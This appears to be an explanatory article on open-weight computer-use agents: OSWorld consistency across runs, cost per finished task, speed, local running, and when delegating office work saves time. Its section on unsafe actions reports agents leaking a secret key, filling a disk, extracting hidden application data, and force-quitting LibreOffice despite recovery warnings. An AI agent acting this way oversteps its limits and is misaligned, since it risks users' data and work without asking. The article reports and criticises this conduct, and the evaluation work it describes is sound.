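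OpenCUA-72B averaged 45.0% on OSWorld but finished 53% of the tasks at least once in three runs. If it had the same 45% chance on every task, it would have finished about 83% at least once (1 − 0.55³). Most tasks were therefore ones the agent could either usually do or hardly ever do.

The same figures also limit how many tasks it could do every time. Let a, b and c be the percentages of tasks that the agent finished exactly once, twice and three times. Then

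a + b + c = 53

a + 2b + 3c = 3 × 45 = 135

The agent finished between 29% and 41% of the tasks in all three runs, provided that both published figures come from the same runs. The share is 29% if no task succeeded exactly once, and 41% if none succeeded exactly twice. This is far more than the 9% expected if every task had a 45% chance of success on each run (0.45³), but less than the 45% on the leaderboard. For unattended work, the share of tasks finished in all three runs is more useful than the leaderboard score. Stronger models may be more consistent.

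### Cost, speed and local running

According to Steel.dev, the full 500-step run of OSWorld 2.0 cost about $259 for MiniMax M3 and $708 for Kimi K2.6, or $2.40 and $6.56 per task. XLANG Lab estimates about $25.50 per task for GPT-5.5 and $72.40 for Claude Opus 4.8.

Most of that money paid for failures, so the cost per finished task is more informative:

| Model | Cost per attempt | Share finished | Cost per finished task |
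| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MiniMax M3 | $2.40 | 4.6% | $52 |
| Kimi K2.6 | $6.56 | 4.6% | $142 |
| GPT-5.5 | $25.50 | 13.0% | $196 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $72.40 | 20.6% | $351 |

The open-weight models are still cheaper by this measure, but the measure leaves out the cost of finding the five good results among 108. The models also completed different tasks, so a user who needs one that only Claude can do gains nothing from MiniMax M3's lower price.

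Open-weight models aren't always cheaper than closed ones. On OSWorld-Pro, Kimi K3 cost $5.51 per task because it wrote about 126,000 tokens per task, while Claude Opus 5 cost $3.36 and finished nearly twice as many tasks. GPT-5.6 Luna, a small closed model, finished 74.4% of tasks at $0.51 each. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next cost less, at $0.20 per task, but finished 55.1%. MiniMax says its new M3.1 Flash costs 70% less than its predecessor on agent tasks.

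The closed models were also faster in these tests. Kimi K2.6 took about 20 minutes per OpenComputer task, roughly four times as long as GPT-5.4. EvoCUA-8B took about a third as long per step as Kimi K2.6, but it used 67 steps per task, compared with 36 for Kimi K2.6. Speed matters less for a job that runs overnight than for one someone is waiting for.

Wei and colleagues ran the smaller open-weight models on two H100 data-centre processors. A home computer would usually be slower, but the compressed Holo3.1 runs on a Mac, so an individual can use it without sending screenshots to anyone. This is an advantage for work with medical records or bank accounts. However, Holo3.1's good results come from OSWorld and AndroidWorld, and the harder tests discussed here don't include it.

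Qwen3.8-Flash-Next is the more interesting option for long tasks, since it finished 19.4% of OSWorld 2.0 in Alibaba's own test. SemiAnalysis counts 125 billion parameters in the main model, 6 billion of them active, and another 51 billion in a lookup table. At 4 bits per parameter, they take up about 88 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of a well-equipped desktop computer. The model generated about 27,000 tokens per OSWorld-Pro task. A computer that produced 10 tokens a second would need 45 minutes to generate that many, plus time to process screenshots.

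### Unsafe actions and harmful requests

A success rate doesn't measure the damage an agent does while working, so XLANG Lab added checks for harmful side effects to some OSWorld 2.0 tasks. In one, an agent uploaded a project to the code-hosting site GitLab and exposed a secret access key stored in one of the files. In another, an agent saw that the computer had 398 megabytes of disk space left, downloaded 372 megabytes of audio anyway, and filled the disk.

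The team also examined 216 attempts by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The agents extracted hidden data from an application in about 14% of tasks and bypassed the normal interface in about 33%. One agent repeatedly force-quit LibreOffice and ignored its warnings about recovering documents.

These percentages don't measure how often the agents caused harm. Editing a file with a script bypasses the interface, for example, but many users would be happy with the result. It is worrying, though, that the agents often forced their way past obstacles when a careful assistant would have stopped to ask. On a real computer, that could lose someone's unsaved work.

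Both of those models are closed, so the counts can't be applied directly to open-weight agents. A weaker agent might do less damage because it gets stuck earlier, or more because it clicks the wrong things. Each extra step on a live machine is another chance to change something by mistake. When a subgoal on OSWorld-Pro was impossible, MiniMax M3 spent an average of 81 steps on it, compared with 20 for Kimi K3 and 10 for Claude Opus 5.

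The success rates on these tests don't measure whether a model refuses harmful requests. For OSWorld-Pro, a contractor removed tasks with safety concerns before testing began. A model that would write a fraudulent email could therefore get the same score as one that would refuse. Refusals are also less dependable in an open-weight model, because whoever runs it can train it further, which may weaken its refusals.

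In some OSWorld 2.0 tasks, the agent has to notice new messages and change its plan. Success on these tasks shows that it can follow new instructions. An agent reading email in real use would also have to distinguish a manager's correction from a stranger's attempt to redirect a payment, and success on these tasks doesn't show that it can.

### Whether routine work can already be left to an agent

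The case for delegating routine work rests mainly on results from short tasks. The best open-weight models finish more of OSWorld's tasks than the students did, and people make mistakes too. Many office jobs consist of the same few operations in the same program, so an average over hundreds of unrelated tasks may understate how reliable an agent is on the tasks it does well. Progress has also been fast. In about four months, the best published open-weight result on OSWorld 2.0 rose from five finished tasks to 29.

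M3.1 Flash still fails nearly three quarters of the tasks in OSWorld 2.0, and small models that look capable on OSWorld can fail almost every task in unfamiliar software. Agents often submit work without checking it, so the user may not learn of a failure until later. The user may then have only a long log of clicks to work from, whereas a person who made an error in an expense claim could usually explain what they did.

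How much checking a job needs makes a big difference. Suppose a person takes T minutes to do a task, the agent succeeds with probability s, and checking the result takes c minutes. If the person has to redo every failure from the beginning, delegation costs c + (1 − s)T minutes of their time. It saves time only if

c < sT

When a task takes a person 96 minutes, using an agent saves time only if checking its work is quick enough. The limit is just over four minutes for MiniMax M3, which has a 4.6% success rate, and about 26 minutes for M3.1 Flash, which has a 26.9% success rate. Twenty-six minutes is enough for many documents. A typical OSWorld task takes a person less than two minutes, so even an agent with an 85% success rate saves time only if the check takes less than about a minute and a half. These limits exclude the time needed to write the instruction and repair any damage.

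Supervised delegation can already make sense for some long jobs, even with a low success rate, as long as the result is easy to check and the agent can't do much harm. Skipping the check requires much stronger evidence, and on present results it would be reckless for long jobs with consequences that are hard to undo, such as payments or visa applications. It is more defensible for a short, reversible task that the agent has already done many times in the same software.

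A user can collect that evidence by running trials. If an agent completes n representative tasks without a failure, its true failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, so showing a rate below 1% takes about 300 trials without a failure. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next cost 20 cents per task on OSWorld-Pro. At that price, 300 trials would cost $60, and someone would also have to check the results. Open weights help because the user can keep the exact version that passed, while the developer of a hosted model may replace it. The user would still have to repeat the trials after an update to the accounting software.
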